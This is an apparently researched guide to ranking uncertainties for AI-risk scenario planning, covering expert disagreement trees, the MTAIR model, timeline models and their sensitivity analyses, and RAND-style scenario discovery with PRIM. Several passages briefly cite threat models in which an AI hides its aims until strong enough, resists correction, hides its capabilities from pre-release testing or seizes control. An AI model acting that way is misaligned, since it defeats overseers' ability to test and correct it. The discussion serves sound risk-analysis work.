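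Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought estimating them rigorously would take much more research. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) added illustrative probabilities to show how two experts' disagreement fits on the tree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks an AI might hide its aims until it is strong enough to act on them, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects it to reveal bad aims before it learns to deceive people. They also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good values and whether it might develop them without help. Each dispute corresponds to one of the six conditions, and readers can choose how much weight to give each expert on each condition.

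Choosing weights separately for each condition can change the overall risk. Suppose Bostrom's views imply a 90% chance of failure on each of the three disputed conditions and Goertzel's imply 30%, with the other three conditions certain. Their overall risks are 73% and 2.7%, which average 38%. Averaging each condition first gives 60% three times, and an overall risk of only 22%. Averaging the overall risks assumes that one expert is right about everything, while averaging each condition allows Bostrom to be right about one question and Goertzel about another. As with overlapping cruxes, a planner has to decide whether an expert who is right about one of the three questions would also be right about the others.

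Cottier and Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) maps disputed hypotheses less formally, linking them to threats and research approaches. One hypothesis, for example, is that the first AI to match humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking will behave like a single agent pursuing a goal. People who think so have more reason to fear an AI that resists correction and to want something close to mathematical proof that it is safe. Another hypothesis is that AI abilities will jump suddenly, which would leave less opportunity to notice and correct mistakes. The arrows show "flows of evidence or soft relations", not strict logic, and the map has no probabilities.

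The map makes it easy to see that several disputes depend on the same hypothesis. It has gaps partly because Cottier had a "clutter budget" and left out weak connections. When a reader questioned one arrow some months later, Cottier was no longer certain why it was there. Planners who draw a map should write down a reason for each arrow as they add it.

### The MTAIR project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out to turn this map into a model that could calculate. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led it. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded its first year, and several of the team were volunteers. They published the model in a series of posts in 2021 and in a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). Its main parts are modules, each with its own nodes and arrows:

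| Module | What people disagree about |
|---|---|
| Analogies and general beliefs | What human evolution and other comparisons suggest about machine intelligence |
| Paths to high-level machine intelligence | Which technologies could lead to broadly human-level AI, and when |
| Takeoff | Whether progress would then jump or speed up, for example through self-improvement |
| Learned optimisation | Whether training could produce a system that pursues aims of its own |
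| Safety research | Whether particular research programmes could make AI safer |
| Failure modes | Whether AI would seize control or people would lose it gradually |

Progress in hardware, neuroscience and AI methods feeds into the first few modules, and their results feed into the later ones. For example, whether advanced AI acts like an agent affects whether it would try to modify itself or design a successor. If it would try, and if this is feasible, a very fast takeoff is more likely, which affects the risk of catastrophe. The model also includes two ways to prevent failure: making AI safe in advance, and correcting it as problems appear.

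The team used Analytica, a program for drawing influence diagrams and running calculations on them. A user can open a module to see its contents, enter probabilities and get new results. The program can also run Monte Carlo simulations, which draw random values for every uncertain node many times and count how often each outcome occurs.

The structure came mostly from published arguments and the team's own understanding, with feedback from other researchers. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the introduction to the posts, invited readers' comments as a further form of expert input. This took little effort and was open to anyone, but the comments came from people who already read forums about AI risk.

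### How far the second stage got

The team planned to collect experts' probabilities once the structure was ready. A decision-maker could then have asked, for example, how the case for one kind of safety research would change if hardware improved faster than expected.

The plan described in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* began with finding out what experts mean by their terms, because averaging their dates for "human-level AI" is pointless if they mean different things by it. The researchers tried pile sorting, a method from anthropology. A participant sorts cards with AI safety terms into groups and explains the choices, while an interviewer asks how the terms relate and whether others would agree. When the team described the plan, it had tested this only on its own members and had not worked out how to summarise the results except by discussing them at length.

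In a comment from about the same time, Englander wrote that the team had built a dashboard for entering numbers, but had not yet done much of the quantitative work or begun formal elicitation. The 2022 report describes an "initial" version of the software that can accept probabilities. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* credits the project with estimates from structured expert interviews, but the project's own posts describe such work only as a plan. The team does not appear to have published expert probabilities for the full map.

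*A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a follow-up from 2023, used a smaller model that did include numerical probabilities. This interactive model is based on an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which divides the risk into six propositions, each with a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true. Users could enter their own probabilities online. The model also represents how widely experts differ (one may give a proposition 15% and another 80%) and lets users combine its result with more general reasons for doubt, such as the poor record of long-term predictions.

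MTAIR therefore produced a detailed map of the debate and later a calculator for one argument within it. It did not show that a group of experts could fill in the whole map or that the results would be useful if they did.

### Models extracted from texts

In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to reduce the labour with language models. A model first reads a text and maps which of its claims influence others, then adds probabilities to produce a Bayesian network. Separating the steps lets a person check these links before the model adds any numbers. Meyer tested the method on Carlsmith's argument and reports that it took minutes instead of weeks, but calls the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary.

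*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the second chapter of Meyer's thesis, estimates that a model of the MTAIR kind takes 200 to 400 hours of expert work. Even a rough automatic draft could save most of that time, but it would still need checking, as the chapter's own summary of Carlsmith shows. The summary lists probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65% for the six premises and an overall risk of 5%, but the six probabilities multiply to 6.4%.

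Today's language models would probably do better than those of early 2025. But writers seldom state how likely a conclusion would be if one of their premises were false, so the models would still have to guess many of the probabilities. A planner could have a language model draft a diagram from each camp's main texts, then ask people from that camp to correct the arrows and supply the probabilities.

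### Comparing structures as well as numbers

Two people can disagree about which questions belong in a diagram. *The promise of conditional forecasting* gives the example of Arjun and Bernice, who consider two questions about how well a government would handle different crises. Arjun sees them as one question about "institutional competence". Bernice thinks the government might manage one crisis well and the other badly, so she needs both answers. A survey with a fixed list of questions would record each person's probabilities but not this difference.

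*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* suggests that each person draw a diagram and then forecast on the other's. Arjun may find that Bernice's diagram has a node he had never considered, or he may accept her diagram and disagree only about one probability. Correcting someone else's diagram is also easier than drawing one from scratch.

Almost no one has tried this comparison. At a forecasting conference in 2023, half of the people in one session wrote cruxes for difficult questions and the other half judged how informative they were. The judges, who didn't know the source of each crux, rated those from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 higher on average than those from people. The session was very small and tested individual cruxes, so we still don't know whether exchanging diagrams helps people find the source of a disagreement.

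### Is a diagram worth the trouble?

Large diagrams quickly become unmanageable. A node with five arrows pointing to it needs 32 probabilities, and in Barrett and Baum's model a single intervention, encouraging safety research, affects 30 separate nodes. Dividing a large map into modules makes it easier to read but does not reduce the number of probabilities. It is better to start with a large map and cut it down. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes a proposal by Ross Gruetzemacher to remove the least relevant nodes from a network and turn the remaining cruxes into short conditional trees. Sensitivity analysis can help find the nodes that barely affect the result. Planners who only want to know which of their top cruxes overlap can probably manage with ten or fifteen nodes.

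Every diagram also reflects the interests of the people who drew it. Cottier and Shah included only ideas that they found plausible and that related to AI working against humans. A commenter pointed out that their map left out deliberate misuse of AI and the question of whether AI developers will be careful without outside pressure. Cottier agreed that the second was a crux, and said the scope was narrow partly because of personal interest. Participants in a workshop on the 2023 Carlsmith model likewise thought it concentrated on AI that seeks power and neglected disasters with no single culprit. They also thought its chain of six steps leaned toward optimism, because it treats survival as the default.

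Unlike a workshop's chart of drivers, a published diagram lets other people see what is missing, but only if people from outside the original group look at it and can change it. Three or four critics from different camps should review the nodes before anyone fills in the tables.

The objection about false precision is harder to answer. If six steps each have a 50% chance, the overall risk is 1.6%. At 60% per step it is 4.7%, and at 40% it is 0.4%. Few people can estimate the probability of such steps to within 10 percentage points, so the final figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more.

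A critic asked Krys, who works on detailed risk models, whether asking experts for the overall risk would be more accurate. Krys answered that, in Krys's experience, experts in elicitation workshops preferred narrower questions. Krys treated whether the narrow answers combine reliably as a separate question, and the critic's strongest doubts were about that. For example, the number of cyberattacks might soar once they become very profitable, or defenders might respond to early losses and limit later ones.

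Choosing axes depends less on the final figure. In the four-node example, automation adds nothing to takeoff speed because an arrow is missing, and that would be true even if every probability in the table were wrong.

The arrows therefore deserve the most scrutiny, and experts may not agree on them. Suppose a second person thinks fast takeoff would leave less time to develop detection, and so gives detection a 30% chance of working if takeoff is fast and 70% if it is gradual. With the rest of the table unchanged, the overall risk rises only from 15% to 16.4%, so in a survey of overall estimates the two people would seem to almost agree. But detection overtakes automation as the second most informative crux, and it now overlaps with takeoff speed. Whether to include timing is another structural choice that can matter. When a forum critic added timing to a model based on Carlsmith's, the estimated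 risk fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

*A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* treats conflicting models as competing experts and combines their results. It also reports that a shared model helped settle a long dispute over old oil platforms off the Santa Barbara coast, with 20 of 22 organisations eventually agreeing on one plan. But nobody can yet measure how an AI far beyond human ability would behave, whereas much of what the oil platform model covered could presumably be measured.

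Combining the models too early would hide information useful for scenario work, so a planner should keep one small diagram for each camp and compare them. If two cruxes overlap in every diagram, they can share an axis. If they overlap in only one, the planner should ask both camps about the arrow that causes the difference, because whether that arrow belongs may be a better crux than either of the original two.

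## Ranking uncertainties by sensitivity analysis of AI models

If every arrow in an influence diagram is defined by an equation, the diagram becomes a quantitative model. A planner can then use sensitivity analysis to measure how much of the variation in the model's output is due to each input. The inputs that account for the most variation are candidates for axes. Anyone with a copy of the model can check this ranking, which isn't true of a ranking based on workshop votes.

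### Changing one input at a time

Suppose a model predicts the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying three independent factors: the number of attacks, the share that succeed and the average loss from a success. The central estimate is $100 million. The logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. (A standard deviation of 0.1 means that the factor typically varies by about 10% either way.)

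The simplest method moves one factor from a low value to a high one and leaves the others at their central values. Analysts draw the results as horizontal bars with the longest at the top, which gives the tornado chart its name. Here the low and high values are the 10th and 90th percentiles:

| Factor | Standard deviation of its logarithm | Damage at low and high values | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
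| Average loss | 0.4 | $60m to $167m | 76% |
| Share that succeed | 0.2 | $77m to $129m | 19% |
| Number of attacks | 0.1 | $88m to $114m | 5% |

The last column comes from a different method. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, so their variances add to 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.21. The average loss contributes 0.16 (76%). Both methods rank the factors in the same order, but the bars make the factors look more equal than they are, because variance grows with the square of the standard deviation.

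### Changing all of them together

Most models are not simple products, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to vary every input at once. They can then calculate two Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, for each input Xᵢ and output Y:

**First-order index = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)**

**Total index = E[Var(Y | every input except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)**

The first-order index is the share of the variance that a planner can expect to remove by learning Xᵢ alone. It is similar to a crux's percent of maximum, but uses variance instead of entropy. The total index is the share that would remain if the planner learned everything except Xᵢ. If the inputs are independent, any difference between the two indices comes from interactions, in which one input's effect depends on another's value.

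Interactions can make a tornado chart badly misleading. Suppose an AI company has two independent safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, and harm occurs only if both fail. In the central case, both work. Changing just one to "fails" causes no harm, so both bars have zero length. Each safeguard's first-order index is only 9%, but its total index is 91%. A planner who dropped both from the list would miss the only way that harm can happen. Using the two safeguards as scenario axes would make their joint failure a separate scenario.

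Estimating Sobol indices is the better method, but it needs more computing. For a model with 33 inputs, a tornado chart takes 67 runs, while the usual way of estimating both Sobol indices takes about 35,000 with 1,000 random samples. That is rarely a problem if each run takes a second.

### Who chose the ranges?

Suppose a second analyst uses the same equation and central estimates but is much less sure about the number of cyberattacks, and raises its standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5. The variances are now 0.25, 0.04 and 0.16. The number of attacks moves from last place to first, with 56% of the total variance, and the average loss's share falls from 76% to 36%.

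The ranking therefore depends partly on the confidence of whoever set the ranges. Experts who are overconfident about a subject will push it down the list, just as workshop members would by rating a driver as fairly certain. A planner should ask several people for their ranges, including someone from each camp, and recalculate the ranking with each set.

### A model of takeoff

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built one of the first detailed models of how quickly AI might progress from useful to transformative. The output is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. The inputs include:

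- the computing power needed to train fully capable AI with 2020 algorithms (best guess 10³⁶ operations)
- how much less would be enough for the 20% level (best guess 10,000 times less, but anywhere from 10 to 100 million times is plausible)
- how fast investment grows, and how much progress extra research buys.

In 10,000 random runs, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of runs ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson also moved each input from a cautious to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement had the most effect, followed by the gap between the 20% and 100% levels, and then the penalty for doing research in parallel. This penalty reflects that doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the speed of progress.

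The ranking applies only to that output. A wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner, because AI starts to speed up research earlier. Lowering the median training requirement by a factor of about 100,000 cuts the median takeoff by only 1.2 years, but moves the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2034. Someone planning for a sudden transition and someone planning for an early one could reasonably use this model to choose different axes.

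The two most important inputs also depend on each other, since the gap can't be larger than the distance still to cover. When Davidson rejected combinations implying that AI could already automate more than a small part of the economy, the median gap fell from 10,000 times to about 2,000 times. A tornado chart ignores such limits, so it can include impossible combinations. The usual Sobol calculation ignores them too, because it assumes the inputs are independent.

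Epoch AI's GATE model uses a similar method, with automation feeding back into both AI research and the wider economy. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), GATE predicts human-level AI in 2034 with its median inputs, and Davidson's model predicts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer figures for computing and algorithms. The dates are close, but both models estimate the training requirement by comparison with the human brain. If that comparison is wrong, both dates could be wrong, and neither model's ranking of inputs would reveal it.

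### When the equation matters more than the inputs

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The scenario came with a model of when AI would match a human AI researcher's coding at 30 times the speed and a thirtieth of the cost. One version of the model extrapolated AI's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. In this version, the horizon started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double for the first time.

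The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In the second case, the number of months needed for n doublings is:

**4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1**

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) points out that the curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, even if AI starts with a horizon of a nanosecond. Ten doublings take 45 months if the doubling time is constant and 29 months if it shrinks. Twenty take 90 and 40 months respectively. The forecasters disagreed widely about how long a horizon AI would need (one said a month and a half, another ten years), but their disagreement hardly matters if the doubling time shrinks.

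The model used the same 10% reduction in every run that included it, so a sensitivity analysis of the inputs that varied would have given this number an index of zero, although titotal considers it one of the most influential in the model.

A planner can avoid this mistake by treating the choice of equation as another input. Suppose AI needs 20 doublings and the first takes either four or five months. The doubling time is constant in one equation and shrinks by 10% with each doubling in the other. If all four combinations are equally likely, the choice of equation accounts for 91% of the variance in the date, and the initial doubling time accounts for 7%.

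Past data could not show which equation was right. titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to the same measurements about equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves, none of which titotal endorses, put superhuman coding anywhere from 2026 to never.

Eli Lifland replied for himself and fellow forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding errors and accepted that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and put the probability above 10% even if the doubling time did not shrink by itself. They also defended estimating important factors that lack data, arguing that leaving a factor out is also an assumption. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model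 should match past data, and considers titotal too strict in places.

The project has since estimated that AI progress is moving at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. That supports the forecast more than the equation, because curves that give completely different values for 2030 can be close together in 2026. A scenario planner doesn't need to decide which side is right, since both sides' arguments suggest that whether progress keeps accelerating is a better candidate for an axis than how capable AI is today.

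### Three versions of a timelines model

The group released a new model in December 2025. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. The model has 33 inputs, covering computing power, staff, the automation of coding, and "research taste" (the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments).

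The input that still dominated was how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this input could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR thought time horizons were too poorly defined to pin this number down, so it built a model with eight inputs that doesn't use time horizons. The new model's median estimate for when AI automates 99% of AI research and development is 2032.

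METR varied each input while drawing the others at random, which is closer to a first-order index than to a tornado chart. The two inputs with the most effect were how quickly further software improvements become harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to take over more of the work. The balance between labour and computing power made little difference, because both grow quickly in the model. METR calls its input ranges educated guesses and spent only about 15 hours on the project.

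METR removed the input that could shift the earlier model's date by 21 years, which is the only reason it is missing from METR's ranking. METR's top two inputs are still useful to a planner. One of them, how much real work AI takes over as it becomes more capable, is close to the dispute between economists and technologists, so it also has support from outside the model.

The AI Futures Project moved in the same direction in a 2026 update. Its preferred method now starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies. A simplified version has three inputs: today's uplift u, the uplift U at which the Automated Coder arrives, and the time d that the quantity "uplift minus one" takes to double. The wait is then:

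**d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]**

Kokotajlo's median values are 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d, which give a wait of 21 months. The table changes one input at a time to other values that the update mentions:

| Input | Kokotajlo's value | Other values | Months until the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift today | 2 | 1.04 or 4 | 44 or 13 |
| Doubling time | 5 months | 2 or 3.5 months | 8 or 15 |
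| Uplift needed | 20 | 32 | 25 |

Today's uplift has the longest bar, but it would make a poor axis because it is a fact about the present, and better measurement could settle it before the scenarios are finished. Its lowest value also comes from a METR study that METR thinks was biased downward. Replacing that value with 1.2, the top of the study's range, reduces the longest wait from 44 months to 33. The doubling time would probably make a better axis because it concerns the future. The two inputs interact, so cutting the doubling time from five months to two shortens the wait by 13 months if today's uplift is 2, but by 27 months if it is 1.04.

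The full model can also use company revenue or the old time horizons in place of uplift. All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the values for each method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. The methods also share the rest of the model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

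### Which inputs separate the camps?

An input can have a high Sobol index even if both camps give it the same range. To find what divides the camps, a planner can run the same model with each camp's values and see which inputs account for the difference in outputs.

This is easiest when the model is a product of probabilities, as in Carlsmith's six-step argument about AI risk. Raising any one of the six probabilities by a tenth of its value raises the risk by a tenth, so the ranking depends entirely on how wide their ranges are or, when comparing two camps, on how far apart the camps' values are. The values below are invented, but the totals are close to the two groups' medians in the 2023 study.

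| Proposition, if the earlier ones are true | Concerned | Skeptic | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI that pursues goals | 90% | 80% | 2% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 90% | 80% | 2% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 60% | 20% | 22% |
| Some systems seek power harmfully | 70% | 40% | 11% |
| People fail to stop them | 60% | 3% | 59% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 3% |
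| **Overall risk** | **19.4%** | **0.12%** | |

Each share in the last column is the logarithm of the ratio of the concerned value to the skeptical one, divided by the logarithm of the same ratio for the overall risks. For "people fail to stop them", the values differ by a factor of 20 and the overall risks by a factor of 158, so the share is log 20 / log 158 = 59%. In this example, an axis about whether people can contain a hostile AI would capture more of the dispute than one about whether anyone builds it.

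If the planner measures the gap in percentage points, each input's effect depends on the order in which the values are replaced. Starting from the concerned values, replacing only "people fail to stop them" with the skeptic's 3% lowers the risk from 19.4% to 1.0%, a fall of 18.4 points. If the planner replaces the other five values first, the same change lowers it from 2.5% to 0.12%, only 2.3 points. The usual solution is to average each input's effect over every possible order, which gives its Shapley value. This works for models of any form, although six inputs already have 720 possible orders.

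The AI Futures Project publishes some of its forecasters' values side by side, so this comparison can be made for a real model. Kokotajlo estimates the rate at which AI's research taste improves at 3, and Lifland estimates it at 2.3. They agree that the best human researchers have about four times as much research taste as the median one. Swapping their values for this ratio would barely change the model's output, however sensitive the model is to it.

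The camps may also reject each other's equations. The planner can then run each camp's input values through both models, which gives four results. If the output changes more with the model than with the input values, the dispute is mainly about how the world works, and the planner should look for an axis in the assumption that separates the models.

### Uncertainties with no input

A sensitivity analysis cannot rank anything the modellers left out. The AI Futures Project learned this when it replaced the *AI 2027* model. With median inputs, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. New input values accounted for about one year of the change, and slower projected growth in computing power and staff for another. About two years came from expecting less help from AI before that milestone, partly because the old model had unintentionally assumed that software improvements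 never get harder to find. The last year came from counting the computing power that experiments need. The old model had no input for this, so a sensitivity analysis could not have ranked it.

Modellers often adjust for such gaps by hand. Lifland moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. Davidson added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff lasting under a year, mostly because AI's abilities might jump suddenly, which cannot happen in the model.

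Some of the uncertainties that these models leave out are about politics and safety. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so they leave out the chance that a government slows it down. Davidson's model cannot predict whether AI will become better than people at deception, or whether it would kill everyone if its aims were wrong. METR expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. Either exception could be a good axis for a government's scenarios, but neither appears in METR's sensitivity chart.

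Planners should therefore compare the model's inputs with the cruxes that experts have proposed. If a crux matches an input, a low sensitivity index for that input in several different models is a good reason to drop the crux. If no input matches, planners can ask a modeller to add one, or judge the crux by its value of information and by whether the answer would change a decision.

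## Scenario discovery: finding the conditions under which a policy fails

In scenario discovery, analysts run a model over many futures, pick out those in which a policy misses its goals, and search for simple conditions that most of these futures share. These conditions become the scenarios, so the axes come from the circumstances in which the policy fails. A sensitivity analysis instead ranks inputs by how much they change the model's output, but an input can change the output a great deal without making any policy fail.

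### Robust decision making, step by step

Scenario discovery is part of robust decision making (RDM), which the US research organisation RAND developed for decisions where people can't agree on the odds. Planners usually start with a forecast and look for the policy that suits it best. In RDM they start with a policy and ask when it would fail:

1. **List four things.** These are the policies to compare, the uncertainties that the planner can't control, the relationships that link both to results (usually a computer model), and the measures of success.
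2. **Run each policy over many futures.** A future is one combination of values for all the uncertainties. The analyst tries to cover the plausible range and does not need to know how likely each future is.
3. **Mark the failures.** A run fails if its result is worse than a threshold that the planner has set.
4. **Find simple conditions that pick out the failures.** This is the scenario discovery step.
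5. **Change the policy and repeat.** The conditions show what the policy needs protection against.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes this as a cycle that repeats until decision-makers settle on a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures.

Suppose an agency plans to test every advanced AI model before its release. The uncertainties include how quickly AI's abilities double, how long a test takes and whether models can hide what they can do. The agency simulates the plan in 1,000 possible futures and counts it as a failure if a dangerous model reaches the public. The plan fails in 200 of them.

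### Peeling the futures down to a box

The usual tool for finding the conditions is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. Each run is a point in a space with one dimension per input. PRIM starts with a box around all the points and cuts away its edges.

At each step, the algorithm tests two cuts for each input: removing the 5% of runs with the lowest values, or the 5% with the highest. It makes the cut that leaves the highest failure rate in the box. If the 50 runs with the slowest AI progress contain only one failure, removing them leaves 199 failures in 950 runs, or 20.9%. If the 50 runs with the quickest tests contain four failures, removing them instead leaves 20.6%. PRIM therefore removes the runs with the slowest progress and repeats the process on the remaining 950.

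The method is "patient" because it removes only a small share of the runs at each step. At 5% a step, it needs about 33 steps to get from 1,000 runs to 180. *Cross-validation and Peeling Strategies for Survival Bump Hunting using Recursive Peeling Methods* (2015) describes the two settings that control the method: the share of runs to remove at each step and the smallest box allowed.

Analysts judge a box by two numbers:

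**Coverage = failures inside the box / all failures**

**Density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box**

Besides coverage and density, Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, considers interpretability, measured by how many inputs the box restricts. PRIM optimizes only density, so the analyst then reviews the sequence of boxes it produces and chooses one that balances all three.

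In the agency's case, suppose PRIM finds a box where AI's abilities double in under four months and a test takes more than six weeks. The analyst then tries loosening the first condition to five months:

| | Under four months | Under five months |
|---|---|---|
| Runs inside the box | 180 | 260 |
| Failures inside | 150 | 165 |
| Density | 83% | 63% |
| Coverage | 75% | 82.5% |
| Successes inside | 30 | 95 |
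| Failures outside | 50 | 35 |

Loosening the condition adds 80 runs, of which only 15 fail. That is 19%, slightly below the failure rate for all 1,000 runs, so the smaller box is a better description of what goes wrong. The larger one might still make a better alarm. It catches 15 more failures and raises 65 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing a failure costs more than about 4.3 times as much as a false alarm. (This counts every run equally.)

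For scenario axes, the smaller box is usually the better choice, because the policy will fail in nearly every story set inside it. The analyst can then remove its 180 runs and search the other 820, which still contain 50 failures. This search might find a second box with a different problem, such as models that hide their abilities even when progress is slow.

An alternative algorithm, CART, splits the runs into branches like a decision tree. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) reports that CART often achieves better coverage and density, but that studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy work, partly because users can choose from its whole sequence of boxes.

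### From California's water to a standard method

Groves and Lempert introduced the approach in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (2007), with a study of water management in California. Benjamin Bryant and Lempert developed it further in *Thinking inside the box* (2010), which examined a proposed US target for renewable energy.

EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to free software for the method, reanalyzes the data from 2010. Of the 882 runs, 89 were cases of interest. PRIM narrows the 882 runs to a box of 45, all of them cases of interest, so the box has perfect density. But it misses nearly half the cases of interest and takes six conditions to describe. That is too many for a usable set of scenarios, so an analyst would go back to an earlier, less pure box.

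RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes a later, full-scale use of the method. The district supplies 26 local agencies that serve about 19 million people. In early 2020, researchers completed a stress test of the district's 2015 plan. They combined 101 climate futures with four projections of housing and water use, three assumptions about groundwater, two sets of rules for pumping water from the north, and the success or delay of a large new water project, for a total of 4,848 futures (101 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2).

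The plan failed if, before 2035, shortages of more than 10,000 acre-feet occurred more than 10% of the time. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The researchers first applied PRIM to the 2,424 futures in which the water project succeeded. The plan failed in 565 of these, or 23%, and three scenarios described most of the failures:

- **High growth.** The plan fails in 58% of these cases. In the rest, rainfall increases in all the regions that supply water, which makes up for the higher demand. Since each growth projection accounts for a quarter of the futures, this one condition covers about 62% of all failures.
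- **Moderate growth in a warmer, slightly drier climate.** Local rainfall drops by more than 1.7% and temperatures rise by more than about 2.5°F, without much wetter conditions in the other regions that supply water. The density is 65%, and the scenario covers more than half of the failures that high growth does not.
- **Low growth with severe drying.** Rainfall drops by more than 22% locally and by about 12% in the northern source region.

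Scenario discovery found that a 1.7% drop in rainfall is dangerous with moderate growth, while the district could tolerate a much larger drop with low growth. A workshop could easily have suggested growth and climate as axes, but it could not have found these thresholds. The district can also use the thresholds as signposts by comparing them with measured trends in temperature and rainfall.

The study also shows how much it matters which futures analysts examine first. The researchers gave most attention to the half of the futures that included the water project, but that half became less relevant when the state later withdrew its permit application. They had also run the futures without the project, and found that the plan fails under a wider range of conditions without it.

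### How much of this exists for AI policy?

No one, including RAND, seems to have published a study that simulates an AI policy across many futures and uses PRIM or a similar algorithm to find the conditions under which the policy fails. People have proposed it several times. *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, based on a 2022 conference talk, introduces the tools to policy researchers, and *Rebooting AI Governance* recommends them for AI. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, recommends software that would generate tens of thousands of futures for AI policy groups, partly because no one is doing this.

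RAND is the obvious place to look for an example because it developed RDM and has a centre for the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people. But RAND's *Expert Insights* lists water, energy and coastal resilience as typical uses of RDM. The AGI centre relies largely on research, games and meetings. Girven, of RAND, reports 52 sessions using nine crisis scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, a robot insurgency, in which players advised the US government on its response.

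With fewer than six sessions per scenario, PRIM would have almost no data to peel. The players also invent their responses as they go, so there is no fixed policy to test. The games are more useful for the first step of RDM, because players may suggest policies and uncertainties that a modeller would have missed.

Other RAND work could also supply parts of an analysis. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models competition between the United States and China as a series of strategic choices. An analyst could fix the US policy in a model like this, vary the assumptions about China, and record which ones lead to bad results. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends measures meant to prevent strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes. A robust policy has the same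 aim, and a stress test could look for the courses on which these measures fail.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also from RAND, recommends setting triggers for revising plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research. Scenario discovery could tie such triggers to a particular policy by showing how far AI can advance before that policy stops working.

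The closest attempt is *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, which applies RDM's principles without a simulation. The researchers chose three yes-or-no axes in advance, collected scenarios for all eight combinations in each of four threat classes, and judged by hand whether particular government capabilities would help in each scenario. They had time to rate 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

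The ratings let the researchers easily compare decision rules, though they consider the resulting rankings tentative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. When the researchers counted only capabilities that would stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use ranked first with 32%.

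This is a useful check on a list of policies, but it reverses the order of scenario discovery. The axes come before the test, so the test can't reveal an axis that nobody thought of.

### What counts as failure

The planner chooses the failure threshold, and that choice can determine the axes. In the earlier licensing example, fast AI progress adds 50 to every loss. If the agency counts a loss above 60 as a failure, licensing early fails in every future with fast progress, where the loss is 80 or 90, and in none with slow progress, where it is 30 or 40. Speed of progress would then define the scenarios perfectly, even though knowing the speed would not change the agency's choice between licensing and waiting.

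The agency could instead measure regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best option available in the same future. Licensing has a regret of 20 if warning signs come before serious harm, because waiting would have been better, and zero otherwise. If the agency counts a regret above 10 as a failure, licensing fails only if warning signs come first, and the agency's choice depends on whether they will.

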